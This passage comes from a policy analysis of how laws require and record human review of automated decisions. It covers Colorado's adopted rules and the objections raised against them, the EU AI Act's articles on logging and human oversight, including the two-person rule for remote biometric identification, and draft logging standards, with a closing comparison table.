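A manager can often agree with a tool without being influenced by it. Suppose each makes the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and the manager never lets the tool's score affect her. If their errors are independent, they will still agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The October draft would have presumed that the score influenced her in all of those cases.

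The adopted passage that Staney quotes lists disagreement with the output as evidence for rebutting the presumption, and doesn't mention consistency as a trigger. This removes the direct penalty for accurate tools, but it appears to widen the presumption, which now starts as soon as the manager looks at the score. The Chamber had asked for a narrower test based on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work.

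There is still a good reason to put the burden on the employer. A rejected applicant can't know what the manager read or how long the review took, while the employer can easily record both. An AI's output can also sway people who have already reached the right answer, as it did some of the dermatology physicians.

An employer could also have the manager record her own judgment before she sees the score. That would probably be the most convincing evidence of independent analysis.

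SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, asked the department for an exemption for sorting, under which a tool would not count as materially influencing a decision if it only picks out cases for human review. That is reasonable for the cases a person then examines in full. It is much less reasonable if the tool's sorting also means that nobody examines the rest, as with the 180 unread applications.

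Lenders complained mainly that they would have too little time to prepare. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that companies might have two months or less between the rules being settled and the law taking effect. In that time they would have to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to the primary evidence, and build systems to track and document their work. The gap between adoption and January 1 turned out to be about six weeks. The Chamber had asked for at least a year.

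The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind the office later. The objection about time is strong, since reviewers hired in a hurry are unlikely to be good. The court's pause gives companies some relief, but they can't plan around it because nobody knows when the judge will rule.

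### Objections from civil society

Consumer and privacy groups worried that the rules would leave companies too many ways out. EPIC, a privacy organisation, commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. They welcomed the proposed rules as a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of them would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". (A deployer is a company that uses the tool.)

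The rebuttal partly justifies this concern. An employer that believes its manager reviewed a case independently can conclude that the law doesn't apply and send the applicant no explanation of the tool's role. The applicant then has little reason to suspect that a tool was involved, and couldn't sue under the law even if they did. Unless the attorney general asks for the evidence, only the employer assesses whether its rebuttal holds.

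Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, proposes recording what human reviewers considered. Thornhill argues that a right to human review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. For example, an applicant told only that "a recruiter reviewed your application" couldn't tell that the manager had relied on an outdated employment history, and so couldn't correct it.

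The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required the notice after a rejection to describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewer. In one of its examples, the employer tells a candidate that it weighted an automated score equally with the interviewers' scores. This description of the company's process is useful to the candidate, but it would not show whether the interviewers paid attention.

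The rules require evidence of a reviewer's time, authority and analysis. Businesses have a point that this evidence costs money to collect, and their critics have a point that an employer could supply all of it for a manager who misses most of the tool's errors.

### The EU AI Act: logs in one article, oversight in another

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. It deals with logging and human oversight in separate articles, and the logging article does not generally require a record of human oversight.

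Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and follow how it operates in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty for the logs it controls. Other laws may set a different period.

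Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

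For most high-risk systems, these articles do not expressly require a log entry that gives the reviewer's name or decision. A bank that uses a high-risk system to score loan applicants might log the time of each score, the model version and any errors, which could be enough to trace how the system behaved. It might also have trained a loan officer and given her full authority to overrule the score, and still have no record of whether she looked at a particular application. The bank would still need that record to defend itself under Article 22 of the GDPR.

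### The exception for remote biometric identification

The Act joins the two duties for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 then sets the minimum content of the log:

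- when each use of the system began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Suppose a railway station camera matches a man to a photograph in a database of wanted people. Two officers each compare the camera image with the photograph, and both confirm the match before anyone stops him. If he turns out to be someone else, an investigator can find out who the officers were and which image they saw. Drug-manufacturing rules similarly require a record of who checked an important step.

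The log doesn't have to show how the officers reached their view or whether one told the other what to expect, as the Sydney nurses often did. A police force that wants to show its officers worked separately should record each officer's answer before either can see the other's. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where remote identification is likely to matter most.

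None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment adopted this year postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Two standards on logging

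Technical standards could fill in what the Act leaves out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting EN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight together, so it is a natural place to connect a reviewer's decision with the system's log. Following the standard will create a legal presumption that a provider meets the requirements it covers, but only if the European Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal.

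ISO/IEC 24970, circulated as a draft in 2025, is an international standard on logging for AI systems. Its stated scope covers common logging capabilities and requirements, and an information model for events, but does not single out human reviewers. An international standard also does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

A company building a review log now would be unwise to wait for either. It can store the reviewer, the exact proposal, the information shown and the decision in its own format and translate them later, but adopting a standard later can't recover details it never recorded.

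### What each regime requires

| Regime | What a company or institution must record about human review | Must it have evidence that review catches errors? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No set format, but it must be able to show that a competent person with authority considered the case | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A and 22C | No set format, but it must be able to show meaningful involvement or provide the safeguards | No |
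| EDPS checklist | Overrides, agreement between reviewers, and results of tests with planted anomalies | Recommended, not required |
| Colorado's adopted rules | To rebut the presumption: evidence such as independent analysis, time, authority, expertise or a contrary decision | No |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Automatic logs of the system's events; no express duty to name the reviewer | Not expressly, though people must be able to oversee the system effectively |
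| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | The people who verified a match, the matching input, the database and the period of use | Not expressly; two people must normally verify each match |
| EN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | No legal duty by themselves | No legal duty by themselves |
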